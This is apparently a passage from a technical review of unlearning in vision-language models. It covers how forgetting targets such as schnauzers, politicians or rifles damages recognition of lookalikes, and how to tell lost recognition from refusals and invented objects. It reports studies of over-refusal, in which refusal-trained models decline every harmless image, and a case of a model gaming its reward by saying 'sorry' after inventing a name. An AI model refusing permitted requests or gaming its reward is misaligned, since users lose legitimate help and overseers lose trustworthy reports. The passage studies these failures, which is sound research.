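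| Joe Biden | Nancy Pelosi, Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump |
| Taylor Swift | Selena Gomez, Travis Kelce, Kanye West |
| Schnauzer | Bichon Frise, bulldog, Dobermann, husky, Labrador, poodle |
| Naruto Uzumaki | Gaara, Kakashi Hatake, Sasuke Uchiha |
| Harry Potter | Hermione Granger, Severus Snape, Quidditch |

The benchmark has three measures:

- **Forget accuracy** is the share of correct answers about the target, on images that were not used in training. Lower is better.
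- **Related accuracy** (the paper's term is "proximate retain accuracy") is the share of correct answers about the related subjects.
- **General accuracy** comes from standard benchmarks such as TextVQA, which asks about written words in photos.

The 50% filter doesn't seem to have worked for every model. Before any unlearning, related accuracy for Naruto was 40.6% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 33.7% on the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B. These figures are averages over the three characters, so at least one character scored below 50% on each model. Li and colleagues may have filtered with a different model or with easier questions.

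### Forgetting schnauzers

Li and colleagues ran each method for 20 training steps, using five to seven images of the target. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after gradient ascent on schnauzers.

| Model | Schnauzers | Six other breeds | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 38.0 → 0 | 82.1 → 63.7 | 58.2 → 58.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 38.0 → 0 | 72.0 → 63.0 | 62.3 → 61.2 |
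| InternVL3-8B | 64.0 → 0 | 98.9 → 48.3 | 61.8 → 60.4 |

InternVL3-8B's accuracy at naming the other breeds fell by more than half, while its general accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 18.4 points on the other breeds, and its general accuracy barely changed. With 100 photos of each breed, the sampling error on InternVL3-8B's breed result is only about two points.

InternVL's larger loss may be partly because it recognised more schnauzers before unlearning. However, the two LLaVA models started with the same schnauzer accuracy, and one still lost twice as much as the other. Their starting accuracy of 38% is odd, because the original MMUBench was supposed to keep only concepts that LLaVA recognised in every image, so the photos or the questions must have changed.

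Li and colleagues give one example of a failure. The original model identified a dog as a Bichon Frise. After gradient ascent, the model described a young puppy and added that it could not determine the breed with certainty.

Other methods did little better on InternVL. Li and colleagues compared gradient ascent with NPO, gradient ascent plus a KL penalty, their earlier method FTTP, and their new method, which protects artificial neighbours of the target ("self-generated proximal visual tokens"). All five left accuracy on the other breeds between 47.7% and 52.9%. None of the methods trained on photos of other breeds, so the comparison doesn't show how much an ordinary retain set of poodles and Labradors would have helped.

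A model can forget a breed without this much damage. Kravets and Namboodiri removed dog breeds from CLIP with no drop in average accuracy on the others. But their method also changed the text encoder, and CLIP only ranked a fixed list of names.

Dog breeds are probably a harsher test than umbrellas. A poodle and a schnauzer have the same body plan, belong to the same category and are possible answers to the same question ("what kind of dog is this?"). For a company that removes rifles, the closest equivalent to another breed would be shotguns, which it may also want to remove. An umbrella has a similar outline to a rifle but little else in common with it, so recognition of umbrellas would probably suffer less, though nobody has measured this in these models.

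### Results for the other targets

Accuracy on related subjects after gradient ascent varied widely with the target and the model. Li and colleagues did not test the public figures on InternVL3-8B because its training makes it less likely to identify some of them.

| Target | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 93.1 → 18.8 | 91.9 → 86.0 | no test |
| Joe Biden | 98.5 → 68.5 | 99.5 → 46.1 | no test |
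| Taylor Swift | 97.8 → 54.4 | 45.7 → 41.6 | no test |
| Naruto Uzumaki | 40.6 → 15.6 | 33.7 → 21.3 | 72.2 → 20.3 |
| Harry Potter | 97.9 → 24.6 | 84.6 → 58.4 | 76.9 → 38.6 |

After forgetting Trump, LLaVA-7B lost 74 points on the people around him, while LLaVA-13B lost only 6. The two models had forgotten Trump himself about equally well, with forget accuracies of 11.1% and 12.4%. After forgetting Biden, the larger model did worse, losing 53 points while the smaller one lost 30, though both had a forget accuracy of 8.0%. These results therefore don't show that larger models are consistently more robust.

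General accuracy never fell by more than 3.8 points in any of these runs, including the one that cost 74 points on related people.

The results also weaken the theoretical case that NPO does less damage outside the target than gradient ascent. NPO kept more accuracy on related subjects than gradient ascent in seven of the 15 combinations of target and model, and less in the other eight. It did better for all three targets on InternVL, but on LLaVA-13B it cut accuracy on the other dog breeds to 49.6%, compared with 63.0% for gradient ascent.

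Li and colleagues report one figure for each setting, without saying how much it varies between runs. Some of these reversals may therefore be noise from training, and a company shouldn't expect a result on one model to carry over to another.

### How the loss grows with training

The number of training steps matters as much as the choice of method. Li and colleagues tried from 5 to 30 steps with their own method, which has a term meant to protect subjects close to the target. They don't name the target in this test, but the figures match those for Biden on LLaVA-7B.

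After 5 steps, the model had forgotten almost nothing, with accuracy of 86% on the target and 98.5% on related subjects. After 15 steps, accuracy had fallen to 12% on the target and 72.1% on related subjects, while general accuracy had slipped from 57.8% to 56.2%. After 20 steps, the model no longer recognised the target at all. By step 30, accuracy on related subjects had fallen to 0.5% and general accuracy to 47.9%.

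Between steps 15 and 30, accuracy on the target could fall by only 12 more points, but accuracy on the related subjects fell by another 72. Two models with nearly the same forget accuracy can therefore be at very different places on this curve, which could explain some of the differences between LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-13B. An engineer removing rifles would benefit from testing the lookalikes every few steps and stopping as soon as recognition of rifles is low enough.

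The test is a rough guide to where that point lies. It used a larger weight on the protective term (1.2, against 0.3 in the main experiments), yet it had removed the target completely after 20 steps. In the main result for Biden, forget accuracy was still 6%, and related accuracy was 75.5%. Li and colleagues give no matching curve on related subjects for plain gradient ascent, which has no protective term.

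Forgetting many subjects at once can do much more damage than forgetting one. In the earlier MMUBench experiments, Li and colleagues made LLaVA-7B forget all 20 concepts together in 120 steps. After gradient ascent, with or without a KL penalty, the model scored zero on the general benchmarks and answered every question by repeating the word "image". The collapse may not be typical, because they used a learning rate 15 times higher than in the later work. Still, a company that needs to remove twenty weapons from a model may find that a method that works for one fails for all twenty.

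### Does visual similarity explain the damage?

Li and colleagues argue that forgetting a target impairs recognition of a subject more when the subject's images closely resemble the target's. They plot LLaVA's accuracy after it forgets Biden on seven other subjects (Hello Kitty, Picasso, Mario, the Hulk, Putin, Trump and Pelosi) against each subject's cosine similarity to Biden in CLIP's image features. Accuracy falls as similarity rises, and they describe the relation as a smooth gradient.

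Seven subjects and one target are too few to establish that. Four of the seven are cartoon characters, a superhero and a painting style, and the other three are politicians. The plot could mostly reflect a difference between these two groups. The politicians look like Biden, but they also share his profession, appear in the same news stories and pose in front of the same flags.

*AUVIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern after using gradient ascent to make LLaVA-1.5 forget eight subjects, one at a time. It tested the model each time on 30 face images of every subject. When the target was Trump, the model's recognition rate for him fell from 93% to 3%. Recognition of Biden fell to 11% and of Boris Johnson to 23%, while Taylor Swift's rate stayed high and Hello Kitty's was largely unaffected. The model is therefore unlikely to have stopped naming people altogether. But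 Biden and Johnson, like Trump, are older men in suits and heads of government, so this experiment also can't show whether forgetting spread through similar appearance or related meaning.

The MMUBench++ averages give some evidence that association matters too. After unlearning, LLaVA-7B averaged 18.8% across the six people the benchmark links to Trump, three men and three women. If each person has the same number of photos, the women (Hillary Clinton, Ivanka Trump and Melania Trump) averaged at most 37.6% (18.8 × 6 / 3), even if the model failed on every photo of the men. Before unlearning, the women must have averaged at least 86.2%, even if the model recognised every photo of the men. Recognition of the women therefore fell by at least 48 points on average, although Trump looks more like Biden or Pence than like any of them.

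The Harry Potter result is stranger. GPT-4 listed Quidditch, a sport, as his hobby. With equal numbers of photos, LLaVA-7B must have recognised Quidditch at least 93.7% of the time before unlearning and at most 73.8% afterwards, a loss of at least 19.9 points.

However, photos of associated subjects may also contain the target. A picture of Quidditch may show Harry Potter on a broom, and a picture of Melania Trump may show Donald Trump. Li and colleagues do not describe checking for this. If such photos were common, the target's presence would explain part of the measured damage.

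The wording of the questions may also contribute. In the published examples, the question about Snape asks for the role's name "in harry potter", and the one about Kakashi asks for his name "in naruto". Both questions name the forgotten target, which gives the model a cue unrelated to the picture. The schnauzer example has no such cue, which is another reason to give it more weight.

Damage to sentence patterns is a less likely cause of the loss on related subjects. In *Forget the Token and Pixel*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that gradient ascent on a whole sentence lowers the probability of ordinary words such as "main" and "picture" along with the target's name. Their FTTP method avoids this by using gradient ascent only on the name and training normally on the other words. If damage to sentence patterns explained most of the loss, FTTP should have prevented most of it. But on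 InternVL, accuracy on the other dog breeds after FTTP was 49.4%, only about one point better than after plain gradient ascent.

Image similarity also does not easily explain the difference between the two LLaVA models. Both use the same CLIP vision encoder, so before unlearning, the cosine similarity between a photo of Trump and a photo of Pence is the same in both models. Yet the damage after forgetting Trump differs by a factor of twelve. Similarity in the encoder's features may influence which subjects are most affected within a model, but the size of the loss must also depend on the language model, the projector or the details of training.

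Li and colleagues also offer a proof that the effect of forgetting on an image depends on its cosine similarity to the target. The proof replaces the overlap between two images' gradients with the cosine similarity of their features, which is justified for a linear model but not for a deep network.

### Whether the vision encoder was trained

In the proof, unlearning changes the vision encoder, but it is unclear whether this happened in the experiments. Li and colleagues trained the models with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a network and leaves its original weights fixed. They don't specify which parts of the model they added these matrices to.

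The 50-point loss on dog breeds could come from altered image features or from the language model alone, so an engineer can't infer from it whether freezing the vision encoder would preserve recognition of lookalikes.

Chen and colleagues built their unlearning method, AUVIC, by putting LoRA matrices in LLaVA's CLIP vision encoder and freezing the rest of the model.

### Recognising other people in group photographs

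A photo service would often receive pictures that show a rifle and something harmless together. Chen and colleagues studied the equivalent problem with people. Their benchmark, VCUBench, has four kinds of photo for each public figure the model must forget: the target alone, other celebrities alone, groups that include the target, and groups that don't. They kept only photos that the original LLaVA-1.5 identified correctly and wrote 20 questions for each about who is present, where people stand and what the context is. The benchmark has more than 15,000 combinations of image, question and answer.

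Target forgetting is the share of group photos containing the target in which the model fails to identify that person. Non-target retention is the share of other people whom the model still identifies correctly. The table gives both as percentages for LLaVA-1.5-7B after it was made to forget Trump, along with its accuracy on a set of science questions.

| Method | Target forgetting | Non-target retention | Science questions |
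|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 84.5 | 30.2 | 63.1 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 85.9 | 26.6 | 63.0 |
| Training towards "I don't know" | 49.1 | 54.5 | 62.9 |
| Single Image Unlearning | 92.4 | 63.5 | 61.2 |
| AUVIC | 93.6 | 83.2 | 63.1 |

After gradient ascent, the model could identify fewer than a third of the other people. The science scores don't reflect this loss, since they hardly differ between methods. Chen and colleagues don't report retention for the original model, but it should be high because they had removed the photos that model got wrong.

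The target score can make a method look better than it is, as one example shows. The original model named both Biden and Trump in a photo. After gradient ascent, it described a man in a leather jacket, probably a musician, and a man in a suit who was a politician or a businessman. Failing to identify Trump counts as successful forgetting, but the model also failed to identify Biden. After AUVIC, it answered "Joe Biden and a man with blonde hair".

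AUVIC trains the model on photos that a small network has altered to make the target easier to recognise, so the model learns to suppress the name even then. It also trains the model to keep recognising similar public figures, chosen from a GPT-written list by how close their names are to the target's in the language model's vocabulary. When Chen and colleagues removed the random sampling from this selection, retention fell from 83.2% to 64.6%.

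This way of choosing whom to protect would work poorly for rifles, because lookalikes such as "umbrella" and "tripod" are not close to "rifle" in meaning. Chen and colleagues also don't report whether the people in the test photos were among those the model was trained to keep recognising. If many were, retention would be lower for people outside that group.

Averaged over all targets, AUVIC scored 97.0% on forgetting and 75.3% on retention, compared with 67.7% and 30.1% for gradient ascent. The paper describes five public figures but gives these averages for six, so it is unclear which targets they cover. Even with AUVIC, the model failed to identify about a quarter of the people it was supposed to still recognise.

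A model may also recognise a related subject alone but not in a group. In the original MMUBench work, Li and colleagues used their Single Image Unlearning method to make LLaVA forget Trump, then showed it a family photo. The model misidentified Trump, as intended, but it also misidentified Melania Trump. When they cropped the photo to show only her, the model named her correctly and mentioned that she was married to Trump. They suggest that the model had used the man in the centre to identify the person next to him.

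This is a single example, but it suggests a simple test for objects. A tester could photograph the same umbrella alone and beside a rifle, then ask the original and unlearned models to name it in both pictures. If the unlearned model fails only when the rifle is present, it can still recognise the umbrella, but either it can no longer use the rifle as context or the rifle now makes it avoid specific names. If it fails when the umbrella is pictured alone, that would suggest damage that doesn't depend on the rifle.

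## Telling lost recognition from refusal and invented objects

Even a photo of an umbrella on its own can give an ambiguous result. Suppose the photo company asks what the object is, and the original model answers "a black umbrella" but the unlearned model answers "a long dark object". Either the image features have deteriorated, or the language model no longer produces specific names for anything long and dark. These faults need different repairs, and the company can't tell from the answer which one occurred. A model may also still recognize the umbrella when it refuses to answer or mentions an object that isn't there.

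### Four checks on one photo

A simple classifier trained on the image features tests the visual pathway without the language model. The testers run a few hundred photos of umbrellas and walking sticks through the unlearned model's vision encoder and average each photo's patch vectors into one vector $h$. They then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ in

$$p(\text{umbrella} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

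Researchers have to score the classifier on photos that weren't used to fit it, because with a thousand or more numbers per photo it can separate a few hundred training photos by chance. If accuracy on new photos is near 50%, while a classifier fitted to the original model's features reaches 97%, the edited model's features no longer separate the two objects in any simple way. Repeating the check on the projector's output shows whether the loss happens there.

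High accuracy from a newly fitted classifier doesn't guarantee that the language model can still use the features, because unlearning may have moved them. Suppose umbrellas originally had features (1, 0) and walking sticks (0, 1). The original classifier subtracted the second number from the first and labelled positive results as umbrellas and negative ones as sticks. After unlearning, umbrellas are at (0.4, 0.9) and sticks at (−0.2, 1.5). The original classifier now gets −0.5 and −1.7, so it labels both as sticks, although a refitted one separates them easily. If the encoder changed but the language model didn't, the language model may fail in the same way. Testers should apply the original classifier to the new features as well as fit a new one.

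A forced choice between labels rules out vague answers. The testers ask whether the photo shows an umbrella, a walking stick, a tripod or a fishing rod. Guessing would give 25%, so a score below about 16% on 100 umbrella photos is unlikely to come from guessing. Either the model now confuses umbrellas with one of the other objects, or it recognises them and avoids the word. To find out which, the testers can replace the other three options with a teapot, a bicycle and a sofa. The model should now choose "umbrella" if it was only confusing umbrellas with similar objects, but should still choose another label if it avoids the word.

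A model that refuses to name an object may still answer a yes/no question about it, since the reply doesn't have to name it. The testers ask "Is there an umbrella in this picture?" about photos of umbrellas and of walking sticks. They subtract the share of "yes" answers for sticks from the share for umbrellas. A model that answers "yes" to 95% of umbrellas and 10% of sticks scores 85 points, while one that answers "yes" to everything scores zero.

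A neutral request to describe the image, one that mentions neither weapons nor umbrellas, can reveal invented objects. To find them, someone has to compare every object in the description with the photo.

The umbrella photo might give these results under each fault:

| Fault | Classifier on features | Choice between labels | "Is there an umbrella?" | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features no longer separate umbrellas from sticks | near 0.5 | umbrella or stick, at random | same answer as for a stick | "a walking stick by a wall" |
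| Name suppressed | umbrella | often umbrella | yes | "a long dark object by a wall" |
| Refusal | umbrella | umbrella, or a refusal | yes, or a refusal | often normal |
| Invented object | umbrella | umbrella | yes | "an umbrella and a dog by a wall" |

Suppose the original and refitted classifiers both identify the umbrella, and the model picks "umbrella" from both lists. The model also answers "yes" when asked about an umbrella and "no" when asked about a walking stick, yet calls it "a long dark object" when describing the photo. The fault then lies in how the model produces names in free text, and repairing the vision encoder would not help. One photo can give this pattern by chance, so the testers need to see it across many photos.

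### Models that recognise what they do not name

In *Can VLMs Truly Forget?*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left the models' weights unchanged and only told each model, in the prompt, not to reveal certain concepts. Any fall in accuracy must come from the instruction, since the model has lost no knowledge.

Their benchmark, VLM-UnBench, uses photos from seven datasets to cover objects, scenes, attributes such as colour, and the identities of people and brands. They ran it on 13 model configurations. Each question has four possible answers. For everyday objects, two wrong answers come from the same broad category as the right one, and the third comes from another. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on COCO, a collection of photos of everyday objects.

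| Instruction | Concepts to forget | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Do not reveal the listed concepts, choose another option | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| The listed concepts "have been unlearned", do not select them | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| The object is X, do not choose the correct option | 0.0 | no test |
| The object is not X, choose from the rest | 32.9 | no test |

The two realistic instructions had almost no effect. The 0% does not prove forgetting, because that prompt contained the answer and the model could avoid it without using the image. SmolVLM2-2.2B, however, still chose the correct answer 99.9% of the time after the same instruction.

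The test format can also make a model appear to have lost recognition. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons before answering, scored 30.4% on the same concepts with no instruction to forget. Tan and colleagues attribute this to weak performance under their multiple-choice procedure. The model is unlikely to be that bad at recognising everyday objects, so the procedure may have failed to capture its answers. A tester who hadn't scored the model before unlearning could mistake such a result for damage from unlearning.

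The wording of the question also affects results for models that have undergone unlearning. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* used HFRU, a method that trains mainly the vision encoder, to make Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct forget three public figures and keep seven others. The researchers asked for the name in two ways ("What's the name of the person in this image?" and "Please identify the person in the image"). They also asked a yes-or-no question that named the person in the photo, so the correct answer was always yes. Each cell gives the percentage of photos in which the model named or confirmed the right person, first for the forgotten people, then for the retained ones.

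| Method | First wording | Second wording | "Yes" to the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.7 / 80.6 | 82.3 / 81.1 | 98.7 / 99.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 / 0.0 | 8.3 / 12.9 | 94.7 / 97.3 |
| NPO | 1.3 / 3.7 | 61.3 / 52.1 | 98.7 / 98.9 |
| HFRU | 0.3 / 99.7 | 0.3 / 99.6 | 3.7 / 99.3 |

After NPO, the model named the retained people in 3.7% of photos with the first wording and in 52.1% with the second. A tester who used only the first would conclude that recognition had collapsed, even though at least half of it remained.

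The last column is harder to interpret, because the questions always contained the right name. A model that answered "yes" to everything would do about as well as the NPO model. HFRU's model can't have been doing this, because it confirmed the retained people but not the forgotten ones.

The researchers found a similar effect when they used gradient ascent to remove dogs and elephants. When asked to describe an image, the model named the retained subject (a giraffe, guitar, horse, house or person) in 8.1% of cases, down from 95.7% for the original model. When asked for a detailed caption, it named the subject in 73.9% of cases, down from 93.8%. Because the apparent damage depended so much on the wording of the request, the description check needs at least two wordings, including one that the engineers did not use in training.

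### Refusals that follow the question

In SAFEERASER, Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 to refuse harmful questions, using a retain set to protect its other abilities. They measured over-refusal by pairing harmless images with questions from the forget set and counting refusals. The table gives percentages, except for the general score, which averages several standard benchmarks.

| Model | Harmful questions refused | General score | Harmless images refused | Harmless images refused, weapon questions |
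|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 10.3 | 64.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B, refusal training | 100.0 | 63.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 7B, with Prompt Decouple Loss | 100.0 | 64.4 | 30.3 | 29.5 |
| 13B, original | 13.0 | 67.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 13B, refusal training | 100.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 13B, with Prompt Decouple Loss | 99.5 | 65.3 | 27.3 | 21.2 |

Refusal training lowered the 7B model's general score by only 0.7 points, even though the model then refused every harmless image in the test. The problem did show up on one benchmark, MM-Vet, which requires free-form answers. Scores there fell from 27.5 to 21.0 for the 7B model and from 30.4 to 18.5 for the 13B model.

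The cause lies in the training data. Questions from the forget set always came with a refusal, so the model could learn to refuse whenever it met that wording, whatever the image showed. Prompt Decouple Loss breaks this link with a third set of examples, $D_{PD}$, which keeps the questions but pairs them with harmless images. The target is the answer that the original model gave. In the notation used for the other objectives, refusal training becomes

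$$J = \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{refusal}}, \theta) + \mathcal{L}(D_r, \theta) + \mathcal{L}(D_{PD}, \theta)$$

When the model is asked how to make the object in an image, the training target is a refusal if the image shows a grenade and an ordinary answer if it shows a teapot. Because the question is the same, the model can fit both targets only by using the image. Chen and colleagues built 9,600 such pairs from 600 images.

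The refusal rate depends on the balance between the terms. When Chen and colleagues varied the weights for gradient difference, the rate was 28.0% with a weight of 0.5 on the forget term and 0.75 on each of the others. It returned to 100% with weights of 1.5 and 0.25. Even with good weights, the remaining refusals vary by subject, ranging on the 7B model from 4.7% for questions about sex to 60.3% for questions about privacy.

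For some methods, the refusal rate on harmless images may include replies that aren't refusals. Models unlearned with gradient ascent gave meaningless answers to the harmful questions and refused none of them, but their refusal rate on harmless images was 100%. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, probably counted meaningless replies about the harmless images as refusals. The refusal-trained models don't have this problem, because they did refuse the harmful questions.

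None of this is evidence that the model confuses similar images. Chen and colleagues did not choose the harmless images for their resemblance to weapons, and the model refused all of them. Many of the questions also describe the object as dangerous, so a cautious reply is sometimes reasonable. *CSR-Bench* (2026) likewise tests reactions to wording by pairing alarming text with a harmless image that explains it.

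A small change would turn this into a lookalike test. The testers would ask the same forget-set question about umbrellas and teapots, then ask a neutral question about both. Suppose the model refuses 45% of umbrellas and 30% of teapots with the forget-set question, but refuses none of either with the neutral question. The wording alone would then account for about 30 points of the umbrella refusals, and the other 15 may come from the umbrella's resemblance to a rifle.

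### Scaling the refusal to the input

Jin, Han and Kim (2026), in *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?*, try to make refusals depend on both the image and the question. Their method, CORE, handles a series of removal requests, and they tested it on 16 in a row. Twelve came from SAFEERASER's six harmful types, which include weapons, and the other four were made up of 80 object categories from ImageNet-R.

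For each forgotten category, ChatGPT writes 20 short descriptions of the images' content and 20 of the questions' content. For grenades, these include visible safety pins and requests for steps to make a harmful product. Small networks score how well a new image and question match the descriptions, and another network gives more weight to the descriptions that fit the likely category. The scores are then used to select from 20 "refusers", which are modified copies of the projector that push the language model towards a suitable refusal.

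The vision encoder, projector and language model stay fixed. If $P(x)$ is the projector's normal output for an image and $\Delta P(x)$ is the refusers' contribution, the language model receives

$$P(x) + \beta\,\Delta P(x)$$

where $\beta$ measures how closely the input matches any forgotten task. Setting $\beta$ to zero restores the original model, so CORE withholds knowledge without removing it.

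Jin and colleagues compute the match between two tasks by multiplying the similarity of their images by the similarity of their questions, then applying a sigmoid function. If $\beta$ uses the same formula, a rifle photo with a harmful question might have a similarity of 0.9 for both image and question, which gives $\beta = 0.69$. An umbrella photo with a harmless question might have 0.6 for the image and 0.1 for the question, which gives $\beta = 0.51$. The refusal signal would be weaker for the umbrella but would not disappear. Jin and colleagues state that $\beta$ runs from 0 to 1, so they may rescale it.

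The wording of the user's question does less to protect harmless requests when the task is to stop naming an object. In one example, CORE refuses to classify a picture of a tank when the user asks for its main subject. A user could ask the same question about a picture of an umbrella, and only the image would distinguish the harmless request from the forbidden one.

After all 16 removals, a model based on Vicuna-7B answered 88.0% of retained questions and gave the right kind of refusal to 90.7% of forgotten ones. The next best method, O³, reached 81.8% and 73.0%. Most of the protection against over-refusal comes from the scaling by $\beta$. In a separate run, removing the scaling cut the share of retained questions answered from 92.9% to 7.7%, but barely changed the share of forgotten questions that got the right kind of refusal (86.2% to 85.4%).

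These figures do not show whether the model still recognizes lookalikes. The retained examples include pictures from other categories, but Jin and colleagues did not select them for their resemblance to the removed categories or report results for similar ones separately. The answer rate counts any reply that isn't a refusal, so a model that called every umbrella a walking stick would score 100%.

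### Tests of over-sensitivity to harmless images

*MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) contains 300 harmless image-question pairs that models tend to refuse. A hundred of them involve "exaggerated risk", such as a dinosaur sculpture in a zoo exhibit, and these come closest to lookalikes. A matching set of harmful requests shows whether a model that rarely refuses harmless requests also answers harmful ones. Like CORE's answer rate, *MOSSBench* counts any attempt to answer as a success, even if the answer is wrong.

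MOSSBench's refusal rates from 2024, which reached 76%, describe models that are long out of date, but researchers still use the test. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied it to models fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. The fine-tuning modestly raised refusals of MOSSBench's harmless requests and also raised refusals of their harmful counterparts. The increase on the harmless requests was larger than on the study's own harmless examples, so a company that tests only on examples resembling its training data may underestimate over-refusal.

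A refusal may also come from a separate safety filter. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tested six such filters on 428 harmless image–text pairs in which one part may look unsafe on its own. The best still flagged 42.5% as harmful. Testers should switch off any filter, or log its decisions, before blaming unlearning for a refusal.

### Objects invented after forgetting

HFRU's first stage trains the model on altered descriptions, in which a dog becomes, for example, a rabbit. The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes five answers for each image, and training favours those that score above the group's average. For images in the forget set, the score of an answer $y$ is

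$$R(y) = -\lambda_1 \times (\text{number of forgotten words in } y) + \lambda_2 \times [\,y \text{ contains a broader term}\,]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. For dogs and elephants, the broader term is "animal" or a similar word. Answers about retained images earn a point if they contain the right name.

Rewarding broader terms encourages the model to replace "dog" with a true answer. In theory, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{R(y)/\kappa}$ and rescales the results to sum to one, where $\kappa$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Suppose that, with the penalty alone, the model answers "an animal" 40% of the time and names a wrong animal 60% of the time. If the extra reward multiplies the weight of "an animal" by nine, the share of answers naming a wrong animal falls to 0.6 / (3.6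 + 0.6), or about 14%.

The experiments agree with this. The table gives the percentage of forget-set images for which Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct confidently named a wrong animal or person.

| Training | Animals | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 3.67 |
| First stage only | 29.00 | 86.67 |
| Both stages | 0.25 | 1.34 |
| Both stages, no reward for broader terms | 27.00 | 99.67 |

The first stage deliberately teaches wrong names, so its high rates are expected. The second stage did not correct them without the reward for broader terms.

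A model can also earn the reward while still inventing an answer. For people, the researchers rewarded the word "sorry" as a sign that the model couldn't identify someone. After reinforcement learning alone, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct invented names for 58% of the people it had been trained to forget. In one answer, it named a French politician, then withdrew the name and said "sorry", which earned the reward. The proof that the reward reduces invention assumes that invented answers never contain the rewarded word, but this one did. Training the model on an explicit refusal before reinforcement learning reduced the rate of invented names to 1%.

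These rates would miss a dog that a caption invented beside an umbrella, because the researchers measured invention only on images of forgotten subjects. For animals, they counted only captions that confidently named exactly one wrong animal, so an imaginary bicycle would not count as an invention. The judge, a language model, read the caption without seeing the image.

The scoring of retained images is also lenient, since "instrument" counts as a correct name for a guitar. If engineers rewarded "object" as a replacement for "rifle", the model might start calling umbrellas objects too, and a lookalike test should not count that as recognition. A test for invented objects in umbrella photos would need a list of what each photo contains and a count of the captions that mention anything else. The original model will also invent some objects, so the test should measure the increase after unlearning.

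## Choosing which part of the model to change

The vision encoder, the projector and the language model do different jobs, so removing the rifle category can harm different tasks depending on which of them the engineers change.

### A rifle and an umbrella in each part

A linear sketch shows why the location matters. Let $x$ be the image, $E$ the encoder, $P$ the projector and $w_k$ the language model's weights for answer $k$, so that the answer's score is $w_k^\top P E x$. Training might change the encoder by $\Delta E$, or it might change the weights for one answer by $\Delta w_k$. The score then moves by

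$$w_k^\top P\,\Delta E\,x \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta w_k^\top P E x$$

The term $\Delta E$ can affect the score of every answer, while $\Delta w_k$ affects the score of only one answer, but does so for every image. In real language models, changes are harder to confine to one answer because different answers share most of the model's layers.

Changing the encoder alters the rifle photo's features so that they no longer lead to the word "rifle". The umbrella's features also shift if they overlap with the rifle's. This can make the model worse at naming umbrellas, counting them and describing their colour, and can harm any image search the company runs on the same encoder. Questions without an image are unaffected because they don't use the encoder. Lin and colleagues report that encoder-only methods tend to suppress recognition better than whole-model training in questions such as "Is there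 a rifle in the image?"

Changing the projector doesn't change the encoder's features, but it does change the vectors that the language model receives. The projector is a small network that processes every patch of every image, so the vectors for both the rifle and the umbrella change. Image search that uses the encoder directly still works, but the model's answers to any question about an image could get worse.

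If the engineers change only the language model, it still receives the original features of both the rifle and the umbrella. It may stop saying "rifle", and perhaps also "umbrella", in text-only conversations as well as in answers about photos. Changing only the language model can preserve perception, but it can also preserve the visual knowledge of rifles, and a simple classifier fitted to the features would still detect them. This is why *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* favours training the encoder. Lin and colleagues found that many unlearning methods hide knowledge that later training can bring back.

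Training every part of the model allows the widest range of changes but takes the most compute. Lin and colleagues warn that it can also degrade general abilities by changing too many shared features.

### How captions separate or join lookalikes

The risk of changing the encoder depends on how close together it places rifles and umbrellas. CLIP learned this from captions. For an image vector $u$ in a training batch, ignoring the rescaling to length one, a training step moves $u$ in the direction

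$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(v_{\text{own}} - \sum_j p_j v_j\Big)$$

where $v_{\text{own}}$ is the vector of its own caption and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to caption $j$. Suppose an umbrella photo gives 0.7 to its own caption, 0.2 to "a rifle leaning against a wall" and 0.1 to the rest. The step then pulls the photo towards its own caption with weight 0.3 and pushes it away from the rifle caption with weight 0.2. Two objects with similar outlines can drift apart in this way because people call them different things.

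Objects that look different can also end up with similar embeddings because their captions are similar. Photos of rifles, hunting dogs and camouflage jackets often have captions about hunting, so training moves their embeddings in similar directions. An encoder update aimed at rifles may therefore affect recognition of camouflage jackets more than recognition of umbrellas.

Training on captions does little to teach an encoder visual differences that captions rarely mention. In 2024, Tong and colleagues collected pairs of photos that CLIP encodes almost identically, although people can easily tell them apart. They chose pairs that an encoder trained without captions encoded differently. If CLIP encodes a rifle and a harmless lookalike this similarly, an update can hardly change the encoding of one without changing the other. Some newer encoders, such as Google's SigLIP 2 from 2025, add training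 objectives that use images alone. That may preserve more visual detail, but there seems to be no published test of whether it protects recognition of lookalikes during unlearning.

The cosine similarities that help testers find lookalikes can also show engineers, before they choose a component, how close the encoder places these objects.

### Changing one part at a time

In *MMUnlearner*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared the components directly. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B and MLLMU-Bench, a set of fictitious people with portraits and personal facts. The model first learned all the profiles, then had to forget what some of the people look like while keeping the facts about them.

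Their method limits which weights the forget term may change. For each weight, it compares the squared gradient of the loss on the forgotten portraits with the squared gradient on everything it should protect. The forget term acts on the weight only if the ratio is at least one:

$$m = \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{(\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}})^2}{(\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{protected}})^2} \ge 1\right]$$

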